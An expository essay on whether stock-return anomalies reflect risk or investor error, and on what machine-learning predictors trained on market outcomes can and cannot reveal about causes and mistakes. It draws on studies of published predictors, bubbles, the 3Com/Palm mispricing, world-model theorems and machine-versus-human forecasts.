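If investors earn a return for bearing risk, they should go on earning it after an economist publishes a paper about it. If the return comes from other people's mistakes, readers of the paper can trade on those mistakes until they disappear. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, applied this reasoning to 199 published predictors, which are facts about companies that had forecast their share returns. They sorted the predictors by the explanation given in the original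 papers, which was risk for 36, mispricing for 117, and not clearly either for the other 46.

Chen and colleagues scaled each predictor so that a portfolio based on it earned 1% a month over the period the original paper studied, and then followed the portfolio afterwards. The predictors attributed to risk lost about 71% of their return, compared with about 42% for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant, as one might expect with 36 predictors, but there is strong evidence that the risk-based returns did not hold steady. They infer that reviewers either mistook mispricing for risk or approved theories about risks that faded.

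This is indirect evidence on the joint-hypothesis problem. Nobody can test every possible theory of risk, but Chen and colleagues point out that generations of economists have in effect searched through them and found little that lasts. That should shift opinion towards mispricing, but only somewhat, because an unstable risk would leave the same record as a mistake that traders corrected, and because returns on many strategies have weakened since about 2004, whatever explains those returns.

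Chen and colleagues also searched for predictors without starting from an explanation. They generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those that had predicted returns well enough to pass a conventional statistical test. After the original sample periods, the average mined ratio retained 51% of its return and the average published predictor retained 53%. Searching the data for 1963 to 1980 also turned up themes that economists published decades later, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue new shares. When they mined the letters in companies' ticker symbols instead, the returns vanished in new data, so the method depends on having informative data. If the data are informative, a machine that has no concept of risk or error can forecast returns about as well as the published research, but it can't identify whether risk or error explains them.

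### Run-ups and crashes

Perhaps irrationality is easier to see when prices go to extremes. Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he says nobody has found a reliable way to identify one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested the "predictable" part. They found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the industry then crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

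Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, and the two-year figure was the same as the market's. But steeper run-ups were much more likely to end in a crash:

| Minimum rise over two years | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
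| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in an arbitrary two-year period was 14% for American industries and 24% elsewhere.

Crashes can be predictable even when average returns aren't, because some industries keep rising and the others usually rise further before they fall. Software shares met the criteria in March 1999. They gained another 54% over the next year, but by March 2001 they were 36% below their March 1999 level. On average, the industries that crashed gained 30% before they fell, so anyone who bet against them immediately would have needed enough money to cover losses in the meantime.

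Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether other information could separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Several warning signs helped predict both crashes and low returns, including rising volatility, new share issues, accelerating prices, and larger gains among younger companies. Sales growth, which should reflect fundamentals, didn't help in the American data. Because they tested many signs on only 40 cases, they corrected for chance findings, and at least five signs remained significant. They conclude that one can identify bubbles in advance "imperfectly, but well enough to predict returns". The American sample is effectively smaller than 40, though, because several of the run-ups belong to the same boom.

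This doesn't necessarily make the buyers irrational. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that the crash evidence doesn't settle whether markets are efficient, since investors may reasonably pay more for a new industry on good news until bad news arrives. A rational bubble that can burst would look similar. If it has a 10% chance of bursting each period, the chance that it bursts within ten periods is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, yet a buyer at any point gets a fair return on average.

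The most extreme cases are harder to explain as rational. In the year after the 15 American run-ups of at least 150%, the shares earned 17 percentage points less than a safe investment. Investors might accept a low return on a risky asset that pays off in hard times, but shares in a booming industry hardly fit that description. The result suggests that buyers were wrong, but it is not strong evidence because there were only 15 episodes and they overlapped.

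### Tests for explosive prices

Central banks and researchers also use statistical tests that look only at the path of the price. The most influential comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*. In simplified form, it fits the equation

change in price = a + b × previous price + error

to a stretch of data. If b is zero, the price wanders without any tendency to return. If b is negative, the price drifts back towards some normal level. The test raises an alarm if b is clearly positive, because then the price rises faster the higher it already is, which statisticians call *explosive*. Phillips, Shi and Yu repeat the calculation for many start and end dates and keep the strongest result, since a bubble that bursts halfway through a long record can make the whole record look as if it were returning to normal. They applied the test to the ratio of American share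 prices to dividends from 1871 to 2010, and it picked out the late 1920s and the late 1990s, among other episodes.

This test flags the rational bubble. On the path that starts at 90, each price change equals 0.05 times the previous price, minus 3, so a is −3 and b is 0.05. The result is expected because Phillips, Shi and Yu start from the theory of rational bubbles, and their test was never meant to show that anyone had made a mistake.

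The test can also signal a bubble when there is none. Suppose the return that investors require on the asset falls unexpectedly from 5% to 4.5%, then to 4% and 3.5%. Its fundamental value rises from 60 to 66.7, 75 and 85.7, so the increases get larger as the price climbs. A long enough run of such falls would make the price growth look explosive. Conversely, if every buyer believed false accounts that put the dividend at 4.5, the price would stay at 90 for years and the test would not detect a bubble.

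One can look for a rational bubble more directly. Its size is the amount people pay for the prospect of reselling forever, so if there is one, a home owned outright should cost more than an identical home with 800 years left on its lease. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2016), in *No-Bubble Condition*, compared such homes in Britain and Singapore and found no difference in price, even at times when many people thought there was a bubble. That is evidence against rational bubbles in housing, though not necessarily in shares. Because the method compares two prices, it needs no estimate of what a house is worth.

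### 3Com and Palm

Lamont and Thaler applied the same strategy to shares. The *law of one price* holds that identical assets should trade at identical prices, whatever their value. Their main example is Palm, a hand-held computer maker owned by 3Com, a profitable networking company. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

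A 3Com share was therefore a claim on 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of everything else that 3Com owned. After the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95.06, so the Palm shares inside each 3Com share were worth 1.525 × 95.06 = $144.97. But 3Com closed at $81.81. The implied value of the rest of the company was

81.81 − 144.97 = −$63.16 per share,

or about minus $22 billion in total. The rest of 3Com included more than $10 per share in cash and securities, and a share can't be worth less than nothing, because its owner can always throw it away.

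A 3Com share was worth at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share, regardless of Palm's prospects or the return investors should demand. If a Palm share was really worth $200, for example, a 3Com share was worth at least $305. A computer program could find that 3Com's price was below this minimum by multiplying Palm's price by 1.525 and subtracting the result from 3Com's price. It couldn't determine which of the two prices was wrong, however, and few assets can be checked this way because few are contained in another asset.

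In principle, correcting the error was also an easy way to make money. A trader could sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for $144.97, buy one 3Com share for $81.81 and keep the difference. When 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the trader could return the borrowed ones and still own the 3Com share. Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, yet it lasted for 47 trading days.

Arbitrageurs have good reasons to leave most mispricings alone. They may be wrong about the value, or be right and still lose money on unrelated news, as when someone bets on oil shares and the price of oil collapses. Optimists may also become even more optimistic and push the price further from the value, which economists call *noise trader risk*. The Palm trade largely avoided all three risks, because gains on one side would offset losses on the other and the handover would end the trade within the year. The main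 risk was that 3Com might cancel the handover, for example if the tax authorities refused to treat it as tax-free. Lamont and Thaler think cancellation was unlikely, although the price gap did close when the tax approval came.

The main obstacle was borrowing the shares. Only about 5% of Palm was on the market. Small investors, whose shares are rarely available to borrow, held much of that, and brokers and institutions generally agreed not to lend theirs straight away. Short sellers had borrowed and sold the equivalent of 19% of the available shares by the first reporting date, 45% a month later and 148% by July. The figure can exceed 100% because a buyer of borrowed shares can lend them out again. The gap narrowed as the supply of shares grew.

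Prices in the options market show how costly the obstacle was. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25. An investor could pay $23.625 for the right to sell a share at $55 in November, and receive $10 for giving someone else the right to buy one at $55. Together, for a net cost of $13.625, these contracts guaranteed that he would sell a share for $55 in November, which was worth about $52.75 in March. Betting against Palm this way was like selling it for about $39, or 29% below the market price. At that price, almost all of the apparent profit disappears. Lamont and Thaler therefore don't claim that traders ignored free money. They call the result "market efficiency with very wrong prices", and the market may even have been efficient by Fama's looser definition, under which prices need only be right to within the costs of trading.

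The cost of borrowing Palm shares explains why nobody corrected the price, but it doesn't explain why investors were willing to pay it. Some owners may have earned fees by lending their shares, but the borrowers then sold those shares to other investors. At the peak, investors who earned no such fee held $2.5 billion of Palm shares. On 17 March, they could have used options to buy the equivalent of a Palm share for 23% less. Lamont and Thaler suspect that many of them didn't know this.

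They call these buyers irrational "for lack of a better word", and apply the term to anyone who gives up money for a non-financial reason, such as liking a company's name, even if the pleasure was worth the price to him. By this definition, the seller of winners would be irrational too. The term also covers buyers who were merely uninformed, and it doesn't account for a day trader who bought Palm in the morning because he had good reason to think he could sell it for more in the afternoon.

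## What does a model trained on situations and outcomes learn?

Market records don't distinguish that day trader from an uninformed investor who bought Palm on the same morning. What a model learns from these records depends on how training scores its predictions.

### What training rewards

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether people who own a share will sell it after its price falls by 10% in a day. Let X be the description of the situation and Y what a holder does, with 1 for selling and 0 for keeping. Given X, the model outputs a number m, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared error, (Y − m)². If 70% of holders sell, m = 1 is wrong for three holders in ten, so the average error is 0.3. With m = 0.5, it is 0.25. The average is lowest at m = 0.7, where it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

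The same holds for any outcome. In a given situation,

average squared error = variance of Y + (E[Y|X] − m)²

where E[Y|X] is the average outcome among all cases with the description X. The model can't change the variance, and the other term is zero only if m equals that average. Training therefore pushes the model towards E[Y|X], though a model with too little data or too simple a form will fall short of it. Cross-entropy, the score that developers usually prefer for yes-or-no outcomes and for predicting words, also rewards the true probabilities most.

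The average error depends only on the model's guesses and on how often each combination of situation and outcome occurs, which statisticians call the *joint distribution* of X and Y. If two worlds have the same joint distribution, training pushes the model towards the same predictor in both, even if people sold for different reasons.

### Panic and margin calls

In one hypothetical world, a 10% price fall frightens 70% of holders into selling, and those who bought their shares with borrowed money are no more likely to sell than anyone else. In another, nobody panics, but 70% of holders bought with borrowed money. After the same fall, their lenders make a *margin call*, a demand for more cash because the shares that secure the loan have lost value. The borrowers have no spare cash, so they must sell. In both worlds, a predictor trained on price falls and sales estimates the probability that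 a holder will sell at about 0.7, and ten million more records would only bring the estimate closer to 0.7.

Now the developer adds each holder's margin balance, the amount borrowed against the shares. The best prediction in the panic world is still 0.7 for everyone, but in the margin world it becomes 1 for borrowers and 0 for the rest, which reduces the squared error from 0.21 to zero. The extra data distinguish the two worlds, and training rewards the model for using that data.

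This still doesn't show that loans cause sales. Nervous people might be the ones who borrow, and they might sell out of fear before any lender calls. Margin balances would still predict sales perfectly. We can use a correlation to predict what will happen when we see a large balance, but we need a causal claim to predict what would happen if someone changed the balance or the terms of the loan.

Suppose lenders relax their terms and make margin calls only after a 20% fall. The next time the price drops by 10%, nobody in the margin world sells, while the panickers and nervous borrowers sell as before. A predictor trained on the old records still makes the same prediction for every world, so it is now badly wrong about the margin world.

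A model that had learned how holders respond to a margin call would predict better under the new terms, because a call would still force a sale. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) states the point formally for models of an economy. A model that has learned people's responses separately from the policy can substitute a new policy and still predict correctly. If it has instead fitted the two as a single pattern, its predictions are off by the difference between the old pattern and the new one. The result assumes that people's responses don't change with the policy.

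The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this assumption often fails. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarises the *Lucas critique* as the claim that historical patterns are a poor basis for policy because any policy would disturb them. In a passage quoted in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), Lucas distinguishes between how a new policy changes the course of whatever it controls and how it changes people's behaviour. In the margin world, the direct effect is that lenders issue fewer margin calls. Behaviour changes later, when investors realise that lenders have become more patient and borrow more. Even a model that accounts for margin calls will then underestimate the sales after a 20% fall if it relies on past borrowing.

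Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* argues that Lucas overstated the problem by treating it as insoluble in principle. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique mattered only modestly for models of monetary policy, whereas Lindé had argued in 2001 that the standard test can't detect the problem in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that small interventions may be safe because the public is slow to notice them. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) similarly holds that the problem depends on whether people perceive a passing disturbance or a change that alters how they make decisions.

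Patterns also break for reasons that have little to do with expectations about policy. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) lists financial crises, new technology and changes in institutions or culture. A developer can't tell from a predictor's accuracy on old records which of the patterns it learned will hold after any of these.

### Losses as labels

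A developer might try to teach a model about irrationality directly, by labelling past trades as sound or mistaken. The simplest way to label them is by whether they lost money. A bet that gains 30 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4 has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = +10, so a risk-neutral trader who knows the odds should take it every time. Yet this method will label the bet a mistake 40% of the time. A predictor trained on these labels will output 0.4, which is the correct probability of a loss but doesn't measure whether the bet was wise.

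Averaging over many cases can remove the luck if the model predicts profit instead of the label. The profit on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 24.5, much larger than its average of 10. The average profit over 100 independent bets has a standard deviation of only about 2.4, so 100 records are enough to show that the bet is good.

Averaging the labels doesn't work, because a label ignores the size of the loss. Another bet that pays +1 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05 loses 1.05 on average, but only 5% of its outcomes are labelled "mistake", so the model would rank it far above the good bet. A short record of profit can also mislead, because 36% of traders who take this bet 20 times never see a loss (0.95^20).

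The cases being averaged also need to be independent. A thousand investors who made the same bet on technology shares in March 2000 count as closer to one case than to a thousand.

More data can't help a model identify which bets were mistakes if the records leave out what the traders knew. Suppose that half the people who take the +30/−20 bet have information that raises their chance of winning to 0.9, and the other half have information that lowers it to 0.3. The bet is worth +25 to the first half and −5 to the second. If the records omit this information, a model trained on them learns that the bet succeeds 60% of the time and makes an average profit of +10. It then rates every one of these bets as good, even though half were mistakes given the evidence the traders had.

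### Planets and board games

Training rewards a model for accurate predictions, however it arrives at them. One way to predict outcomes well is to work out what produces them, so a model trained on correlations could also learn the process behind them. Researchers have tested this in settings where, unlike in markets, they know what that process is.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fit its force predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square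 of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at 10 of those moments, without telling them that it was a force. The models' guesses of the force at the other moments were mostly poor. This small test of models that are now more than a year old is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

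Experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what such predictors learn instead. Networks trained on sequences of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for the next move and blurred others, much as a predictor that outputs 0.7 for both panic and margin calls blurs the two.

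The design of the network matters too. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the earlier network received its data. Each coordinate was split into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They gave their own transformer continuous coordinates and only the two latest positions, and could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When they gave it 100 positions, its activity encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but encoded almost perfectly the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, the shape Kepler had described decades before Newton explained it.

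The version that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training the network to predict therefore didn't favour the deeper explanation. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's version by restricting what the network could use, and they chose the restriction knowing that Newton's laws need only the two latest positions. Nobody knows what the equivalent restriction would be for a market.

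### When an agent must have a model of its world

Theorems about decision-making agents support a more optimistic view. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In the panic and margin worlds, for example, an agent that forecasts sales well after lenders relax their terms must answer 0.7 in one world and 0 in the other, so something in the agent must reflect which world it is in.

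Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a holder will sell. The holder would normally sell with probability 0.7, but the agent knows that someone will block the sale with probability q. The chance of a sale is then 0.7 × (1 − q), so the best guess switches from "sell" to "keep" when q passes 2/7. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original 0.7. Changing other variables in the same way reveals what causes what, although weak causes may go undetected if the agent is less than optimal.

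The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Either panic or margin calls could explain the original records of price falls and sales, so an agent trained on those records alone could do well under the new lending terms only by luck.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment that stays the same and an agent that can pursue many different goals. Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They ask the agent to choose between two goals, such as getting that result at most k times in a series of attempts or getting it more than k times. A competent agent pursues the likelier one, so the value of k at which its choice flips reveals p. If the agent can handle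 goals with up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.22 for goals of 11 steps to 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even if we can't infer anything about these probabilities from its choices.

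The orbit predictor is no counterexample to either theorem, because it neither adapted to changed environments nor pursued goals. Real markets fall short of most of the conditions:

| Condition | Which theorem needs it | Do markets meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions after every kind of local change to the relevant variables | Richens and Everitt | History contains few such changes, and nobody can run the rest as experiments |
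| The agent's decisions don't affect its environment | Richens and Everitt | Roughly true for a small trader, false for a large fund |
| A finite set of states, each reachable from every other | Richens and colleagues | No, since some bankruptcies and closures are permanent |
| Probabilities that stay fixed over time | Richens and colleagues | No, since rules, technology and traders change |
| The agent observes the whole state | Richens and colleagues | No, since motives and many debts are private |
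| Competence at many goals with several steps | Richens and colleagues | Not for an agent trained only to make a profit |

Some of these conditions may be stricter than necessary. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the other theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random. But the goals in that proof refer to hidden states, and Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may not need to know about those states. An agent that could reliably steer a market into and out of panics would have to encode how panics behave, while one that only has to make a profit might not.

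These theorems are enough to reject the general claim that trained systems learn only correlations, but they don't show that any actual trading model has learned what causes trades. Richens and colleagues caution that an agent doesn't necessarily plan with the model encoded in its choices. And if two things happen at the same moment, such as a wave of fear and a fall in price, the agent need not encode which caused the other.

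### Learning about panic

A model may still learn to track panic without being explicitly trained to do so, if panic helps predict the outcomes it is trained on. Suppose half of today's sellers are frightened and half have received margin calls, and the model must predict who will sell more tomorrow. 80% of the frightened sellers will, but only 10% of those who received margin calls will, because most have now satisfied their lenders. A model that can't tell the two groups apart predicts a probability of 0.45 for everyone, with an average squared error of about 0.25. Distinguishing the groups lets it predict 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other, which halves the error.

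Training will reward the model for separating the two groups if its data contain clues, for instance if people who receive margin calls sell exactly enough to meet them. The word "panic" need not appear in the data. The distinction would not improve the model's score if there were no such clues, or if both groups behaved alike the next day. The model would also learn distinctions only as fine as the task requires, so it might group frightened sellers with well-informed ones who expect more bad news, because both keep selling.

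A better model might accurately represent panic as the cause of a sale. It could then explain the sale and predict what would happen if the holder calmed down, but knowing the cause isn't enough to judge whether the sale was rational. A frightened holder may be right to sell at once if thousands of others are frightened too and the price will keep falling until they have finished selling. The holder who received a margin call had no choice that day, but she may have acted irrationally by borrowing so much in the first place. Judging whether either of them made a mistake also requires knowing what they had reason to expect and what they wanted, which can't be determined from their trades alone.

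## Can a machine's forecast serve as the standard of rational belief?

A learned predictor could estimate what a frightened seller had reason to expect, though it may not reveal what she wanted. If a rational action is one that maximises expected utility, we can judge it using only accurate probabilities and a statement of the person's aims. Suppose a client tells her broker that she is risk-neutral and will sell after one period, and then buys the asset for 90. A predictor with a long record of accuracy forecasts an average price of 90.8 next period. With the dividend of 3, buying brings her 93.8 on average, while putting the 90 in the bank would bring 94.5, so the purchase was a mistake given her own aims. This judgement doesn't require anyone to label trades as irrational.

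The predictor supplies only the probabilities. Suppose it forecasts that the next price is equally likely to be 106 or 80. Buying brings in 96 on average, which is a good deal for the risk-neutral client. But a client who must pay a bill of 90 next period should keep her money in the bank, because half the time the asset would leave her with 83. Both clients have the same forecast, and the right choice differs only because their aims do. Those aims have to come from a client's instructions, a fund's mandate or the law, since no one can infer them from trades alone.

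Someone also has to restrict the predictor to information the buyer could have had. Comparing the two forecasts assesses the purchase but not the reasoning behind it, so the buyer who relied on a horoscope counts as rational whenever her forecast matches the machine's.

It is harder to show that a person should have believed what the machine forecast. One argument for that claim is that if two forecasters have the same information and one is reliably closer to the truth, the other must be wasting some of that information. Economists have turned this argument into a method for measuring bias.

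### How to measure the gap

The method has five steps:

1. Collect dated forecasts that people made.
2. For each date, train a predictor only on information that was public by then, in the form in which it was then available. This matters because statistical offices go on revising their figures for years.
3. Use the predictor to forecast the same quantity.
4. Subtract the machine's forecast from the person's. The difference is the estimated bias.
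5. Check over many years whether the difference predicts the person's errors.

Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 3% and the machine forecasts 2.4%. If the machine has made the best possible use of the information, inflation will average 0.6 points below her forecast on such occasions, though she may be right on any one of them. Her average squared error will exceed the machine's by the average squared gap between their forecasts, which measures the accuracy she loses by misusing the information.

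### Economic forecasters

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, applied the method to American forecasts of inflation and economic growth a year ahead. They used three surveys, which cover professional forecasters, households, and executives and forecasters at financial firms, and compared forecasts from the mid-1990s to 2018. Few people stay in the surveys for long, so they compared the machine with positions in the range of answers, such as the median, and not with named individuals. Their predictor condensed hundreds of economic and financial series into about 70 variables and fitted an equation of the form

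outcome = a + b × person's forecast + weighted public information

They fitted it with an *elastic net*, a type of regression that shrinks each weight towards zero unless the data support a larger one. If the forecaster had already made full use of the public information, the best equation would set b to 1 and everything else to zero, so the machine's forecast would match hers.

The equation includes her own forecast because she may know something that isn't in the data. Suppose public data point to inflation of 2%, but her hunch is 4%. She gives the hunch a weight of 0.4 and forecasts 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8%. If the right weight is only 0.2, she should have forecast 2.4%. The machine has no access to the hunch, but it can learn from her past record that the best prediction is halfway between her forecast and the public figure, which is also 2.4%.

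The machine was more accurate than the median respondent in every survey. Its average squared error was 15% lower than the median professional's for inflation and 12% lower for growth, and 38% lower than the median household's for inflation. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that all types of respondent gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to public data. The machine's gains were especially large after 2013, when professionals had plenty of computing power, though a forecaster in 1995 might have lacked the computing power to do better. From 2013 to 2018, the median professional's growth forecast exceeded the machine's by 38% of actual growth.

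The machine's forecasts were imperfect, however. Bianchi and colleagues calculated which mixture of the machine's and the professionals' forecasts would have been most accurate in hindsight. For the median professional's inflation forecasts, it was 68% machine and 32% human, so the machine's corrections went in the right direction on average but were about 50% too large. The machine also failed to detect the Great Recession of 2007–2009 as it began. Its errors were similar in size to the professionals', so by this standard the professionals missed the recession mostly because of bad luck.

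### Stock analysts

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, studied forecasts that matter more directly for share prices. They compared analysts' predictions of American companies' earnings per share from 1986 to 2019 with those of a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups by a series of thresholds and predicts the average outcome for each group. They trained 2,000 trees on the latest one or two years of data, including financial ratios, share prices, economic statistics and the analysts' own forecasts. The table gives average figures in dollars per share, with squared errors in the last two columns.

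| Forecast horizon | Actual earnings | Analysts' forecast | Machine's forecast | Analysts' squared error | Machine's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.290 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | 0.323 | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | 0.341 | 0.413 | 0.343 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | 1.167 | 1.320 | 1.194 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 1.387 | 1.771 | 1.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

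Analysts' two-year earnings forecasts were too high by an average of 38 cents a share, or 28% of actual earnings, while the machine's average error was close to zero. Its squared errors were only 2–8% lower than theirs, though, so the machine also failed to predict most of what analysts got wrong about particular companies. Subtracting 0.384 from every two-year analyst forecast would have reduced the average squared error by 0.384², or about 0.147, which is more than the machine's improvement of 0.112. However, nobody in 1986 could have known the right amount to subtract.

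The gap between the analysts' forecasts and the machine's also predicted share returns. Van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted companies by the size of this gap relative to the share price. Shares in the fifth of companies with the most over-optimistic forecasts lost 0.14% a month on average, while shares in the fifth with the least optimistic forecasts gained 1.32%. This suggests that investors shared the analysts' optimism and paid too much. Risk is unlikely to explain the difference, because the shares with the optimistic forecasts were more exposed to market swings and should have earned more.

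These results are good evidence that the published forecasts were biased, but analysts don't always publish what they believe. An analyst who benefits from pleasing the companies she covers might publish a high figure while expecting a lower one. Her forecast would be biased without her being irrational. Van Binsbergen and colleagues allow for such incentives and take no position on where the bias comes from.

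### From forecasts to decisions

Most traders don't publish forecasts, so an observer has to infer their expectations from their choices. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out what the observer must assume to do this and applied the result to judges in New York City. The judges decide whether to release or detain defendants awaiting trial, based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court.

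A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk. Or she may think that mistakes about this kind of defendant are especially serious, or have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. Released defendants are a poor guide because, as the review *Man and machine* (2026) explains, they aren't comparable to detained ones if judges also act on information missing from the data.

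Rambachan proves that mistakes cannot be detected without further assumptions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferences cannot be inferred without them. He assumes first that only certain characteristics, such as race or age, affect how much the judge minds each kind of error, while others, such as past failures to appear, matter only as evidence of risk. He also assumes an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear. An observer can calculate this limit from the outcomes of cases decided by more lenient judges, because the court assigns cases almost at random.

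In a made-up example, all the defendants are of one race. Among those with no past failures to appear, a lenient judge releases 98 out of 100, and 6 fail to appear. If all 100 had been released, at most 8 would have failed, counting the two who were detained. A stricter judge releases 60 out of 100 comparable defendants, and 2 fail to appear, so at most 6 of the 40 she detained, or 15%, would have failed. But she also released some defendants with past failures, and 30% of them failed to appear.

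If her beliefs were accurate, she would release defendants whose risk was below some threshold and detain those above it. Whatever she noticed in the courtroom, the average risk of any group she released would then be no higher than the threshold, and the average risk of any group she detained would be no lower. Her threshold would have to be at least 30% and at most 15%, which is impossible. Rambachan's test looks for such contradictions among defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect the judge's preferences.

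He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risk. In the 2022 draft of the paper, replacing their decisions with an algorithm's at these extremes never lowered his measure of social welfare. Someone had to choose how to weigh missed court dates against time in jail, and depending on that choice, full automation could reduce the measure by up to 25%.

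*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, shows why allowing for private information is important. The researchers went back to the paperwork for a sample of decisions that the data couldn't explain. Every one was explained by an error in the records, charges from outside the county or details of the case that the database left out. Treating these decisions as mistakes by the judges would have been wrong every time. Rambachan's test allows for facts that the judge knew and the database omits, but it could give the wrong result if the database contains facts that the judge never saw.

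Outcomes aren't missing for investors, because we can see how a share performed whether they kept it or sold it, at least when they are too small to move the price. But assumptions about their preferences are no easier to justify. Suppose an investor sells shares that have risen since she bought them and keeps those that have fallen, and the ones she sells go on to do better. Her habit counts as a prediction mistake if the price she paid affects only her forecasts, but it could reflect a preference if she enjoys closing a trade at a profit.

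### Patterns that appear in hindsight

Even rational investors can leave a record that seems full of mistakes. *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* (Martin and Nagel, 2021) models risk-neutral investors who make the best possible use of their information. In the model, a company's payments depend on many characteristics, but investors don't know the weight of each one. They estimate the weights from past data and set prices accordingly.

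Suppose companies with many patents pay an extra amount per share, and nobody knows how much. Investors start out thinking the extra is probably close to zero. The data so far give an estimate of 3, but they are noisy, so investors sensibly settle on 1.5. If the true amount is 2, these companies will on average pay 0.5 more per share than investors expected. An economist studying the complete record years later will find that patents predicted high returns. If the true amount had been 1, she would have found that they predicted low returns. In either case, the investors had made the best estimate they could.

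With a single characteristic, such errors soon become small as data accumulate. But when there are roughly as many characteristics as companies, there are too few data to estimate every weight precisely, and the later economist finds many patterns. Martin and Nagel show that standard tests on the complete record then reject market efficiency with high probability, even though no investor has misused any information. They point out that these tests assume rational expectations, which means treating investors as if they had known the weights all along.

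Tests on new data remain meaningful. To predict next year's returns, the economist can use only past records, which investors have also seen and taken into account. If she still predicts returns reliably, investors have probably missed something, or are being paid for taking a risk.

Both forecasting studies use new data in this way, so the objection doesn't defeat them, but it does undermine some earlier research. Previous studies had found that forecasters' revisions to their predictions helped predict their remaining errors, which suggested that they reacted too slowly to news. Bianchi and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when they used it to predict new data. Similarly, van Binsbergen and colleagues report that simple linear models of earnings, often built from variables already known to have worked, lost most of their power to predict returns after the 2000s.

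Hindsight can still enter through the choice of method. Bianchi and colleagues tried several algorithms and found that the elastic net worked best and random forests did poorly, while van Binsbergen and colleagues relied on a random forest. A forecaster in 1995 could hardly have known which algorithm would suit her task. A large gap between human and machine forecasts that lasts for decades is strong evidence of bias, but a small one may only show that a later researcher chose a better algorithm.

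### Language models that remember the outcome

Language models make this problem much worse, because their training text often includes what happened next. A current model asked whether technology shares were a good purchase in March 2000 can use text about the later crash to answer, and by that standard every buyer would look foolish. This is a form of *look-ahead bias*, the error of judging a past forecast or decision with information that became available only later.

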